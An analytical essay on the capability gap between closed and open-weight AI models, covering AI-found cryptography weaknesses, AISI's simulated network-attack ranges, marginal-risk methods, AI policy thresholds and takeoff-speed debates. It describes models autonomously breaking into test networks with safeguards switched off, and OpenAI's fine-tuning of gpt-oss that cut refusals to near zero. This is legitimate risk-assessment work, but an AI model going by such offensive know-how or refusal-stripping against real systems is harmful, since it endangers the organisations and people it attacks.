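A run of cryptography discoveries at the end of 2026 looks at first like another jump. On 30 November, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, a family of encryption methods designed to withstand quantum computers. Unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack these methods. NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) reported that independent researchers considered the result a theoretical surprise with no practical use, because the attack needs a quantum computer with at least 2^1000 qubits, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. According to WSOC-TV's *Anthropic says it found a theoretical way to crack encryption*, the cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi, who saw the work before publication, called it deeply remarkable and thought that prompting Claude had produced all of it.

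Two days later, American security agencies announced that several AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affect some cryptography now in use but pose no immediate and widespread threat, according to Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*. In a joint statement on 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed that they had separately found such weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are unrelated to the lattice papers, and the companies have withheld the methods. In response to the findings, they have moved the replacement of their own encryption forward from several years away to the first half of 2027, as ABC News' *AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI find weaknesses* (2026) reports.

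Nobody can yet say whether this was a jump, because there is no score. Calculating a success rate would require knowing how many problems the models tried and failed to solve, which can't be inferred from a few published successes. Measuring a trend would require a metric that also applies to earlier results. Cryptographers could base one on the number of steps the best known attack on a given method needs. If people had been halving that number every ten years and a model halved it five times at once, the model would be about fifty years ahead of the trend. That would be a discontinuity in cryptography, but it wouldn't show how far the model was ahead of other models.

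The known dates suggest a quick series of advances more than a single jump. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two attacks found with Mythos Preview. One significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, and the other worked against a shortened version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Neither affected a system in use. Four months later, newer models at two companies had found weaknesses in cryptography that people rely on. To find out how much of this ability was new to the models, testers would have to give Mythos Preview and Kimi K3.1 Pro the same problems, tools and amount of expert help, and count how many problems each could solve.

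## When does a gain change what people can do?

A capability gain matters most when it turns a task that models almost never complete into one they usually do. The task also has to be one that people couldn't already do with an open-weight model, a search engine or a hired expert. Most useful work has many steps, and one failed step can spoil the rest, so models can improve steadily on an index for a year while still failing at the same long jobs, then start finishing them within a few months.

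### Why long tasks change suddenly

Suppose a task has n steps, the model must get every one right, and its chance of success at each step is p, however the other steps went. Then

chance of finishing = p^n

A modest-looking gain in per-step success rate, from 90% to 99%, turns a model that nearly always fails a 32-step task into one that usually succeeds.

| Success per step | 8 steps | 32 steps | 100 steps |
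|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 43% | 3% | under 0.01% |
| 97% | 78% | 38% | 5% |
| 99% | 92% | 72% | 37% |

Many of the tests in an index are closer to single steps than to whole jobs. On a benchmark like ARC-AGI, a gain of eight ECI points multiplies the odds of success by about 5.4. That would raise a model's success rate on single steps from 90% to 98%, and its chance of finishing a 32-step task from 3% to 52%. At 14 points a year, closed models gain eight points in seven months without any jump on the index.

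Testers can anticipate such a change by counting completed steps as well as finished tasks. With a 90% chance of success at each step, a model completes an average of about 9 of the 32 steps before it fails. At 97% it completes about 20, and at 99% about 27. Counting steps helps forecasters more than users, because a model that stops at step 20 is useful only to people who can do the other 12 themselves.

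### AISI's simulated company network

The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step attack on a simulated company network, tests a whole chain of this kind. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, in 3 of 10 runs. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that by May a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed it in 6 of 10 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

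If the steps were independent and equally hard, raising the success rate per step from 96.3% to 98.4% would double the share of runs that finish the attack, from 3 in 10 to 6 in 10.

Ten runs are too few to establish that the newer version was better on this network, since two equally good models would differ by at least three completions about a quarter of the time. But the newer version also completed a second simulated network, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 runs, which the earlier version had never done, so the improvement was probably real.

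Tests of separate skills did little to predict which models would finish the network. UC Today noted that Mythos Preview solved over 85% of tasks for people with one to three years' experience in security, about as many as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Neither of those models had finished the network. Compounding may not fully explain the difference, though, because Mythos Preview also solved 73% of AISI's expert-level tasks and may have had skills that the others lacked.

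Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) describes sceptics who pointed out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of hacking tests. That is a good argument that Anthropic was not far ahead of OpenAI. The gain in capability was still just as large, since no model could finish the network before April and two could by May.

### Where the formula fails

AISI's own results show that the steps aren't equally hard. If they were, the average number of steps a model completes would also determine how often it finishes. The models finished less often than that:

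| Model | Average steps completed | Expected to finish, if steps were equally hard | Finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 22% of runs | 0 of 10 |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 25% of runs | 1 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, April | 22 | 46% of runs | 3 of 10 |

The result in any one row could be due to chance, but the models finished four runs in total, while the formula predicts about nine. This is probably because some of the later steps are much harder than the rest. AISI found, for example, that GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled.

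A single hard step can make progress even more abrupt than the formula suggests. If a model always succeeds at 31 steps of a task and always fails at the remaining one, its average success rate per step is 97%. The formula predicts that it will finish about a third of the time, but it never finishes. If the next version can also get past that one step, it will finish every time.

The model can also retry a failed step. If each attempt has an 80% chance of success and the model gets one attempt per step, it would finish all 32 steps less than once in a thousand runs. With two attempts per step it would finish 27% of the time, and with three, 77%. This assumes that a failed attempt does no damage and that each new attempt has the same chance of success. Retries use tokens, and AISI allowed up to 100 million per run. Mythos Preview was still making progress near that limit, so it might have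 finished more attacks with a higher one.

The 96.3% also depends on how AISI divided up the attack. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups the same 32 steps into nine milestones. With nine milestones, 3 completions in 10 imply a success rate of 87% per milestone, and 6 in 10 imply 94%. These percentages restate the completion rate and are not a sound basis for predicting how a model will do on a different network.

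After Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones, AISI concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access. The test network has a deliberate route for the attacker to find and has no defenders, and the model isn't penalized for setting off alarms.

### A network with defences

AISI then built a harder test, Zero Energy, with the American security company SpecterOps. It imitates a company doing sensitive commercial research, with stronger protections and no planted attack route. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The typical run took GPT-6 Astra 42.6 hours and cost $429, while GPT-6.2 Astra's took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

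Astra and Sol are much closer on tests of separate skills. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Astra scored 100% and Sol 94% on short network-attack tasks. They scored 100% and 85% on finding and exploiting software flaws, and 52% and 51% on avoiding detection. It would be hard to predict from these scores that one model would succeed every time on Zero Energy and the other never would.

The result has important limits. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and one standard Windows protection didn't work in the simulation. A configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The network had automatic protection but no security team to respond, and it was smaller and simpler than most real ones. Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets.

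Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre nevertheless thought it perhaps likely that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own. Given how far open-weight models are known to lag, he expected them to reach a similar level during 2027. The abrupt change on Zero Energy was between two closed models, so testers need the result for Kimi K3.1 Pro on the same network to find out how much Astra adds beyond the models people can download.

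### Uplift compared with what?

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) defines the marginal risk of releasing an open model as the risk the release adds beyond closed models and existing technology such as web search. The same reasoning applies to a new closed system, with open-weight models counted among the things people already have. Human experts count too, since companies and criminals can hire them.

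Kapoor and colleagues assess the risk a model adds in six steps. The analyst names the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources, and describes the risk and the defences that exist without the model. Then the analyst looks for evidence of added risk, asks how easily defenders could respond, and states the remaining uncertainties. They checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found that six of the studies were incomplete.

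How much a model adds to a risk can depend on what people could already do without it. A language model may give accurate information about dangerous pathogens, but much of it is on the internet anyway. Kapoor and colleagues cite two studies in which the models of the time gave people no significant advantage over internet access in finding such information. They also judged the added risk from automated searches for software flaws to be low, because attackers already had tools for this and defenders could use the new ones too. By contrast, making fake sexual images of real people had taken some skill with tools like Photoshop, but fine-tuned open models let almost anyone do it, and nobody could recall the models.

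Uplift also depends on who is using the model. A security expert may need help with only one difficult step of an attack, while a beginner needs help with every step. AISI's Zero Energy test measured only what the models could do alone. People also differ in which open-weight models they can already run. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card lagged the frontier by a year or less. Someone limited to a home computer may therefore gain more from a new closed system than a company that can run Kimi K3.1 Pro.

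### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

OpenAI made such a comparison in August 2025, before publishing the weights of gpt-oss. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the larger of the two gpt-oss models as an attacker might. They assumed the attacker could spend millions of dollars on computing but couldn't build a model like gpt-oss from scratch.

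Rewarding the model for answering unsafe requests cut its refusals to almost zero without making it less capable. The researchers then tried to improve its biology skills by training it to use a web browser and giving it specialist material, and its hacking skills by training it on 264 practice challenges. They compared its results with those of three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and OpenAI's closed model o3.

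In biology, the fine-tuned model was generally the best of the open-weight models, but often only slightly. Its clearest lead was on a new test about why laboratory procedures go wrong. On four more tests, which OpenAI ran with the non-profit SecureBio, it scored about 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek's model with browsing and about the same as o3. The version OpenAI planned to release had less of an advantage, and on most of the biology tests another open-weight model already scored about as well.

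The extra training hardly helped with hacking. OpenAI's o3 matched or beat every version of gpt-oss, and no model completed any of five simulated networks without hints.

Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss would add only a small risk. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and agreed that even the fine-tuned model stayed below the company's "High" capability level in both fields, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). The researchers also received outside feedback, including from SecureBio and METR.

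The researchers fine-tuned gpt-oss but not the other open-weight models it was compared with. Those models would probably have scored higher with the same training, so the true marginal risk may have been even smaller than the measured one. But the researchers used small training sets and simple tools, and an attacker with better data and tools might have made gpt-oss more capable than OpenAI did.

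The same study would need a different baseline today. By July 2026, CAISI had judged the open-weight GLM-5.2 to be about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, a closed model released four months after gpt-oss. That month, UK AISI and CAISI also reported that Kimi K3 had completed The Last Ones. OpenAI used different simulated networks, so the results aren't directly comparable, but we can no longer assume that open-weight models will fail such a test. An open-weight model as good as GPT-5.2 would have been a large advance in August 2025 but would have added very little a year later.

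### Small steps that add up

The main weakness of marginal comparisons is that they can miss gains that add up across releases. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of open-weight releases could reach dangerous levels of capability even if no single release is a clear step change.

Suppose each new open-weight model scores two ECI points higher than the one before, and a rule allows any release that adds less than five. Every model would be allowed, and seven releases later the newest would be 14 points ahead of the first. If the first model succeeded at 90% of single steps, and the steps behaved like ARC-AGI tasks, the chance of finishing a 32-step task would have risen from 3% to 83%. No single release would have raised it by more than 15 percentage points.

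Competition between companies makes this worse, because each can argue that its own release adds almost nothing beyond its rival's last one. Marginal-risk clauses in company policies allow this argument.

One reply is to measure gains from a baseline set on a fixed date. The seventh release then counts as a 14-point gain, which is the real change in what people can do since that date. But the first six models are already public, so stopping the seventh prevents only the last two points of that gain. Measuring from a fixed date shows how much the risk has grown, but it is a poor guide to whether one more release will do harm.

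The other reply is to set an absolute threshold, a level of ability that calls for action however small the last step was. To reach OpenAI's High level in biology, for example, a model must give beginners meaningful help towards creating known biological threats. This still involves a comparison, because "help" means enabling beginners to do more than they could without the model. Whoever sets the threshold therefore has to specify what beginners already have. If that includes the best open-weight model of the day, the baseline again moves as open-weight models improve.

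Defenders of marginal comparison can answer that small steps give people time to adapt. If a gain is spread over seven releases in a year, organisations can update their security after each one, which they can't do partway through a single 14-point jump. But the extra time helps only if people use it. Haigh advised organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date, which suggests that many haven't kept up.

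The marginal comparison is the right one for a decision about a single release, because it measures what that decision changes. But it also needs an absolute threshold, set before the series of releases begins, because by the time the total gain is alarming there may be nothing left to withhold.

### Removing hacking data from Kimi K3.1 Pro

A developer can also hold back the open-weight baseline in one field. Moonshot AI left hacking data out of Kimi K3.1 Pro's training but kept general coding. The company did not want to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*.

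The removal lowered the model's score on Moonshot's internal test by 9.5 points, which roughly halves its odds of solving a problem. Outsiders haven't verified that result. Colville observed in *Closing in on Mythos 5* that the released model was still only a few points below Anthropic's Mythos 5 on an important hacking benchmark.

The effect on the baseline was smaller, because DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scores higher on that test than the released Kimi. The best score among downloadable models is about 5 points lower than it would have been if Moonshot had released the unrestricted version. The removal is no reason to lower the baseline in other fields. An evaluator who used Kimi K3.1 Pro as the only baseline for hacking would count part of the effect of Moonshot's restrictions as progress by the closed models.

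Moonshot's aim is a relative standard. If "absolute frontier" includes closed models, the company can release models with stronger hacking skills each time Anthropic or OpenAI raises that frontier.

### When open models are already good enough

A large lead on an index may change nothing for someone whose task an open-weight model already does well. In the results that Moonshot published and IT之家 reprinted, GPT-6 Astra is 26 points ahead of Kimi K3.1 Pro on HLE-Diamond. But Kimi scores slightly higher on answering questions about scientific charts using Python (93.4% to 92.8%) and on searching the web for hard-to-find information (92.1% to 91.5%). A company that needs only these kinds of work has no reason to pay for Astra's lead.

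Finance may be another example. PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier* reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro beat Astra on a financial research benchmark and that Tencent's Hy4 came first in a blind test judged by 213 finance professionals. Benchmarks leave out much of what a bank would care about, such as how a model handles the bank's own messy records, so these results are a reason to try an open-weight model but don't prove that it will be good enough.

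Once both models can do a task reliably, the cheaper one is usually the better choice. On hacking tasks that both models solved every time, AISI paid $15.17 per task for Claude Opus 4.6 and estimated $6.12 for GLM-5.2. Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, compared with $0.28 for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

An unreliable model can also be good enough if its user can easily retry after a failure and recognise a success. Kimi K3 finished The Last Ones in one run out of ten. If its true success rate is 10%, someone who ran it 20 times would have an 88% chance of at least one success. Wallace and colleagues point out that attackers can make many attempts when they search published code for flaws on their own machines, but not when they are trying to stay unnoticed on somebody else's network. GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox are an example of the first case.

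Sometimes the person limits how much work gets done. A programmer who reads every change before accepting it can't use a model's ability to work alone for ten hours, and may get as much done with a weaker open-weight model. If the programmer stops checking each step, the stronger model's advantage returns. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a 100-step job 37% of the time, and raising the per-step rate to 99.5% increases that to 61%.

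## How have laws and company policies written relative thresholds?

Few laws or company policies that compare AI models require a leap. A US export rule of January 2025 exempted closed models below the level of the best open-weight model, but a model just above that level could need a licence. The European Union's AI Act covers models that match the most advanced ones. Anthropic once set a specific threshold, a fourfold increase in effective compute, but measured it against its own earlier models rather than open-weight ones. OpenAI and Meta have also written clauses that compare models.

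| Text | Baseline | Unit | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| US export rule, January 2025 | best open-weight model | training operations | any excess, if also at least 10^26 |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | most advanced models of any kind | capability, or 10^25 training operations | equal or better |
| EU Code of Practice, July 2025 | an earlier model judged safe | benchmark scores | more than a negligible gain |
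| Anthropic, October 2024 | its own last fully assessed model | effective compute, or months of elicitation | fourfold, or six months |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | competing developers | lead in development | "significant" |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | a rival's system with weaker safeguards | OpenAI's risk levels | High or Critical |
| Meta, February 2025 | everything else people can use | catastrophic scenarios | from impossible to possible |

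### The American rule on open-weight models

Of these texts, only the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) used the best open-weight model as its baseline. The bureau, which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, wanted to keep the most capable models away from China and other countries under an American arms embargo. It required a licence to send a closed model's weights abroad if training the model took at least 10^26 arithmetic operations. The bureau would normally approve applications for 18 allied destinations, such as Britain and Japan, and deny most others. Foreign customers could still use the model over the internet.

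The bureau did not restrict open-weight models. It knew of none trained with more than 10^26 operations and considered them less capable than the best closed models. It also thought that, for now, the benefits of publishing them outweighed the risks.

A developer also needed no licence for a closed model trained with fewer operations than it would take to train one "as capable, according to an aggregate of widely used benchmarks", as the most advanced published model. The bureau reasoned that nobody would have a motive to steal a closed model when a better one was free to download.

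Suppose matching Kimi K3.1 Pro would take 3 × 10^26 operations with the most efficient published methods. A closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations would be exempt, and one trained with 4 × 10^26 would need a licence. If matching Kimi took less than 10^26, the exemption would make no difference, because models trained with less than that needed no licence anyway.

The limit could "float upwards", in the words of the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow*, as developers published better models, but it could not fall. Better training methods reduce the number of operations needed to match a given model, but the bureau ruled out lowering the limit to account for this because it wanted to give exporters certainty.

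The bureau said the exemption was for less powerful models, but the rule counted operations, which do not reliably indicate how powerful a model is. An inefficient developer could therefore need a licence for a model worse than the open-weight one it was compared with. GPT-5 probably took about 11 times as much computation as Kimi K2.5 and scored only slightly higher. If GPT-5 had scored two ECI points lower, it would have been the weaker model despite using far more operations.

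A company with secret methods seven times as efficient as the published ones could stay just under the limit and be exempt despite leading the best open-weight model by about eight ECI points. The bureau knew that closed developers had such methods, because it cited them as one reason closed models were ahead.

It did close one loophole in the count. A developer can save operations by training a small model on text written by a larger model. If unpublished data from a single model accounted for more than 10% of the training, the developer had to add the operations spent generating that data. If that model was itself unpublished, the developer also had to add the operations spent training it.

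Companies that built closed models from open weights, as Cognition did with its coding model, had an allowance for extra training. They needed no licence unless that training exceeded 2.5 × 10^25 operations or a quarter of the number needed to match the best published model, whichever was higher. (The bureau's own explanation of the rule gives the first figure as 2 × 10^25.)

This rule would have covered Claude Fable 5.2's weights if Anthropic had trained the model with at least 10^26 operations, and with more than it takes to match Kimi K3.1 Pro, whether Fable's lead over Kimi in late 2026 was 18 points or one. Anthropic would then have needed a licence to send the weights abroad, or an exception that the bureau offered to American and allied companies with strong security.

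The choice of benchmarks would have mattered more. Kimi K3.1 Pro was ahead of GPT-6 Astra on the old version of the Intelligence Index but behind it on the new one. An official would therefore have concluded that matching Kimi took more computation than matching Astra if they used the old version, and less if they used the new one. The bureau let exporters classify their own models using official guidance or ask for a ruling, but it did not name the benchmarks.

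### A fixed limit on chips replaces it

The rule never took practical effect. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Bureau of Industry and Security announced the rule's withdrawal in *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025). The bureau promised a replacement but did not say when it would come or what it would contain, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule* (2025). The old text was still in the regulations in January 2026, according to the same firm's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*.

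The control on model weights formally ended on 19 November 2026. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that a new rule removed it and tightened the controls on chips. Exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the data centre gives companies based in China, Macau or an embargoed country remote access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". A chip's total processing performance is its speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation.

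The Framework applied its strictest chip controls to chips of 4,800 units or more, so the new limit equals 2,500 chips at that level. Running at full speed in 16-bit arithmetic, those chips would need more than four years to perform 10^26 operations. The limit does not depend on how good the best open-weight model is. It may still change, because the bureau is accepting comments until 19 January 2027, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

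### The European definition

The EU's AI Act of 2024 puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", including testing the models and reporting serious incidents. A model belongs to this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI models". The baseline is therefore the frontier, including closed models, and a model only has to match it to qualify.

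Fable 5.2 qualifies under this definition. Kimi K3.1 Pro might not, since it is 18 points behind. But the Act also presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. Developers can contest the presumption, and the European Commission can change the number as methods and hardware improve. Developers who publish a model's weights still have these duties under the Act, although the American rule did not control models with published weights.

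Without the fixed computation threshold, a model could lose its high-impact status because other models had overtaken it, even though it was as dangerous as before. The threshold also makes the law easier to apply, because a developer knows how much computation it plans to use before anyone can benchmark the finished model.

The Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, lets developers go without independent outside evaluators if a new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference model must already have passed a full risk assessment, and the developer must know that model well. The new model may score no more than negligibly higher than the reference model on the relevant benchmarks.

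Anthropic could not use Claude Opus 5.5 as the reference for Fable 5.2 under this provision if Fable's gain of seven index points came with higher scores in fields such as hacking. A developer also could not use Kimi K3.1 Pro as a reference until someone had assessed its risks and found them acceptable, even though anyone can download it.

### Anthropic's fourfold rule

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out which tests and safeguards the company's models need. The October 2024 version required a comprehensive assessment of any model that was "notably more capable" than the last one assessed this way. A model met this condition if its scores on automated tests represented a fourfold increase in effective compute, or once six months of fine-tuning and other elicitation work had accumulated.

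The fourfold increase can be converted into time:

time to quadruple = ln 4 / ln(yearly growth in effective compute)

If developers use five times as much computation each year and their methods become three times as efficient, effective compute grows by a factor of 15 a year. It then quadruples in 0.51 years, or about six months. Other estimates of the pace give different results:

| Assumed pace | Time for a fourfold increase |
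|---|---|
| 5 times the computation and 3 times the efficiency each year | 6.1 months |
| 5 times the computation and 6 times the efficiency each year | 4.9 months |
| 14 ECI points a year | 4.8 months |
| 8 ECI points a year | 8.3 months |

Ho and colleagues estimated the sixfold gain in efficiency. The last two rows use their conversion, in which a fourfold increase equals about five and a half ECI points. A new leader typically gains about two points, so at the recent pace a new assessment would be required after about three such gains. The fourfold rule set a schedule for retesting, and a model could meet it without being ahead of trend.

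Anthropic measured from the last full assessment rather than from the previous release, so several small gains counted together. It would have compared Fable 5.2 with one of its own models, not with Kimi K3.1 Pro. The threshold would have been of little use if the baseline had been the best open-weight model. Closed models already led by an average factor of about seven in early 2026, so a typical new model would have exceeded the threshold without unusual progress.

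### What companies may do when rivals catch up

Anthropic promised in earlier versions of its policy to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3, from February 2026, makes a pause depend on Anthropic having a significant lead over competitors. The argument for this condition is that a pause achieves little if a less careful rival is about to build the same thing. Critics can reply that it lets every company in a close race justify continuing development, when companies are most tempted to skimp on safeguards.

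Open-weight models hardly affect this condition, because whether a lead is significant depends on the nearest competitor. In late 2026, Fable 5.2's scores were far above Kimi K3.1 Pro's but barely above those of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Judging by those public scores, Anthropic's lead was too small to have committed it to pausing. Even Anthropic can't be sure how large its lead is, because it can't see OpenAI's unreleased models.

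OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 relies mainly on absolute levels of danger, called High and Critical. OpenAI judges whether a model gives beginners meaningful help with biological weapons by comparing it with the tools available in 2021, so later open-weight releases don't raise the baseline.

A separate clause lets OpenAI reduce its safeguards if another developer releases a system at the High or Critical level without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer. The last condition is easy to meet when the other system is an open-weight model, because users can remove that model's safeguards and almost any that OpenAI keeps would be more protective.

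OpenAI could invoke this clause only by showing that Kimi K3.1 Pro had reached High in a particular field, such as hacking. Kimi's distance from the frontier is irrelevant, because the model could reach High while staying 18 points behind on a general index, or close most of that gap without reaching High.

Under Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025, a model is at the critical level if it would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a catastrophic scenario and Meta cannot reduce that risk. Meta would then stop developing the model. At the next level down, a model would give significant help towards such a scenario without making it possible, and Meta would not release it.

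The word "uniquely" makes the result depend on which model comes first. Suppose two companies build models that can each guide a beginner through the same catastrophic attack, and nothing else can. The first model uniquely enables the attack, but once people can download it, the second doesn't. Meta couldn't apply the test to Fable 5.2 from an 18-point lead alone, because it would need to know whether people could carry out a particular attack with Fable but not with Kimi K3.1 Pro or any other means.

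### Fixed limits or moving ones

A threshold set at a fixed number of training operations goes out of date in two ways. If developers use five times as much computation each year, the largest training runs become 25 times as large in two years, so a threshold that once covered only the leading models soon covers ordinary ones. If methods also become three times as efficient each year, training a model as capable as one that took 10^26 operations in January 2025 takes about 1.1 × 10^25 two years later. The threshold then excludes new models as capable as those it was meant to cover.

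A threshold based on a fixed level of ability stays useful longer than one based on a count of operations. Helping a beginner make a known biological weapon is as dangerous in 2030 as in 2025, however many operations it takes to train a model that can do it. Testers still have to replace their tests as models improve, and experts may disagree about whether a model has reached the level, which is harder to determine than the number of operations.

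Relative thresholds keep pace with progress, but a single developer can loosen them. If a company in any country had published a model that took 10^27 operations to match, the American limit would have risen tenfold for every closed model. No official would have had to approve the increase, and the limit could not have come down again.

For export control, this loosening makes sense. Guarding a closed model against theft protects little once a better one is free to download, and the bureau's exemption rested on that reasoning. The reasoning is much weaker for rules about testing and safeguards. A stronger model on Hugging Face does not protect a hospital from the mistakes of the closed model it relies on. A company that sells easy access to a dangerous ability also reaches many people who could not run a model as large as Kimi K3.1 Pro themselves.

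Lawmakers and companies can prevent a careless release from loosening a rule by limiting which models count towards the baseline. The Code of Practice counts only models that have passed an assessment, and OpenAI's test for biology counts only tools available in 2021. As a result, developers may have to restrict a closed model even if it adds nothing to what people can already download.

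## What does the gap say about the speed of takeoff?

If AI systems began to speed up AI research, closed models would pull further ahead of open-weight ones, even if open developers kept copying them as quickly as before. By late 2026, the closed models' lead showed no clear sign of this. Closed models have improved almost twice as fast since April 2024 as before, but at a steady rate. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimated that AI's help with AI research was not yet strong enough to keep progress accelerating by itself. This estimate is rough, and other plausible figures would reverse it.

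### What counts as fast

Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted takeoffs by how long they last: minutes to days for a fast one, months or years for a moderate one, and decades or centuries for a slow one. *Superintelligence 6*, a summary of his chapter on the subject, gives his formula for the speed:

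rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. A system that does its own research adds to the effort as it gets better, so progress speeds up unless further improvements become harder at least as quickly.

To time a takeoff, we need to know when it starts and ends. AI Impacts points out that the criteria for these points are usually ambiguous. Models are already better than people at some tasks and worse at others, so two observers could disagree by years about when human-level AI arrived.

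In 2018, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed a test that avoids this problem by using world economic output. Under his test, takeoff is slow if output doubles over a four-year period that ends before the first one-year doubling begins. Output takes about 23 years to double at 3% annual growth, and doubling in four years requires 19%.

A slow takeoff by this test would still be very quick. Suppose AI does the same kinds of work as people, human output stays at 1, and AI output triples every year. World output first doubles within a year when AI output rises from 1 to 3 and the total from 2 to 4. In the four years before that, AI output rose from 1/81 to 1 and the total from 1.01 to 2, which is almost a doubling. Any growth in human output would make this a slow takeoff. If AI output quadrupled every year instead, the total would have risen by only half in the four years before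 the first one-year doubling, and the takeoff would be fast.

World output may also speed up too late to serve as a warning. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, expects regulation and slow adoption to keep economic growth near its usual rate until a very powerful AI acts on its own. In that case, nobody would observe the four-year doubling. Model scores are available within days of a release, but they don't measure either kind of takeoff directly, because nobody knows which ECI score corresponds to 19% growth or to superintelligence.

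### The argument over a leading project

In September 2021, Yudkowsky and Christiano debated in writing whether one project could jump far ahead of everyone else. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* traces the dispute to Yudkowsky's 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson. Hanson expected a gradual AI revolution like the Industrial Revolution, with many people improving many technologies over decades.

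Christiano argues that before anyone builds an incredibly powerful AI, someone will build a slightly worse one. That system would already be worth a great deal of money, so companies would have invested heavily in it and its predecessors. By the time AI could transform the world, they would have tried most of the promising ideas, which would make it hard for a single project to get far ahead.

Christiano applied the same reasoning to AI that improves AI. At some point a system would make the whole research field twice as productive. The next doubling might take six months and the one after that three. If the times kept halving, all the later doublings would take a year in total. He therefore expected explosive progress too, but he thought people would see it building up. Takeoff could still be abrupt in one case, he thought, if people refused to use AI for AI research and then suddenly changed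 their minds.

Yudkowsky replied that a small change in a design can have an enormous effect. The reaction in a nuclear reactor dies out if each splitting atom causes an average of 0.999 more to split, but it keeps growing if the average is 1.001. Chimpanzees have brains much like ours, but they haven't built even part of a nuclear power station. He agreed that a weaker AI would come first, but perhaps by only a month or an hour.

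Yudkowsky also doubted that investors would know where to look. The Wright brothers built their aeroplane for a tiny fraction of what the world was spending on transport, because few people had recognised the right approach. Similarly, one company might spend a billion dollars on the crucial method before anyone else had spent a hundred million. Yudkowsky saw AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players, as a break in the trend. Christiano thought it showed what happens when a large laboratory enters a field that had belonged to individual programmers, and that this could not happen again once the whole industry was competing.

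The record since then looks more like Christiano's picture. New leaders on the ECI have typically held the lead for only about seven weeks. The open-weight DeepSeek-R1 reached many of o1-preview's scores a little over four months after o1-preview's release. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made their jumps in hacking in the same month.

This is good evidence against the idea that a new method gives its inventor a long lead today. It is weaker evidence against Yudkowsky's main claim, because he expected ordinary competition to continue until some system crossed the threshold. The two men struggled to find something to bet on because both would forecast the next few years by extending existing trends.

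### How a fixed delay becomes a larger gap

A project can get far ahead even if nobody makes a sudden breakthrough. Let C(t) be the best closed model's score at time t, and suppose open-weight developers reach every level after a delay L. Then

gap = C(t) − C(t − L)

The gap is the progress that closed models made during the last L months. At 14 ECI points a year and a lag of four months, it is 4.7 points. Epoch AI measured a larger gap of 8 points in early 2026, mainly because it counts near-ties as catching up when it estimates the four-month lag. If closed models improved five times as fast, the gap would be 23 points with the same four-month lag.

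A lead of 23 points equals 20 months of progress at today's rate. Cunningham and colleagues warn that large gaps in capability like this could open between developers with relatively small differences in technical skill. The score is only one factor in whether such a lead would let its owner overpower all rivals, which Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage.

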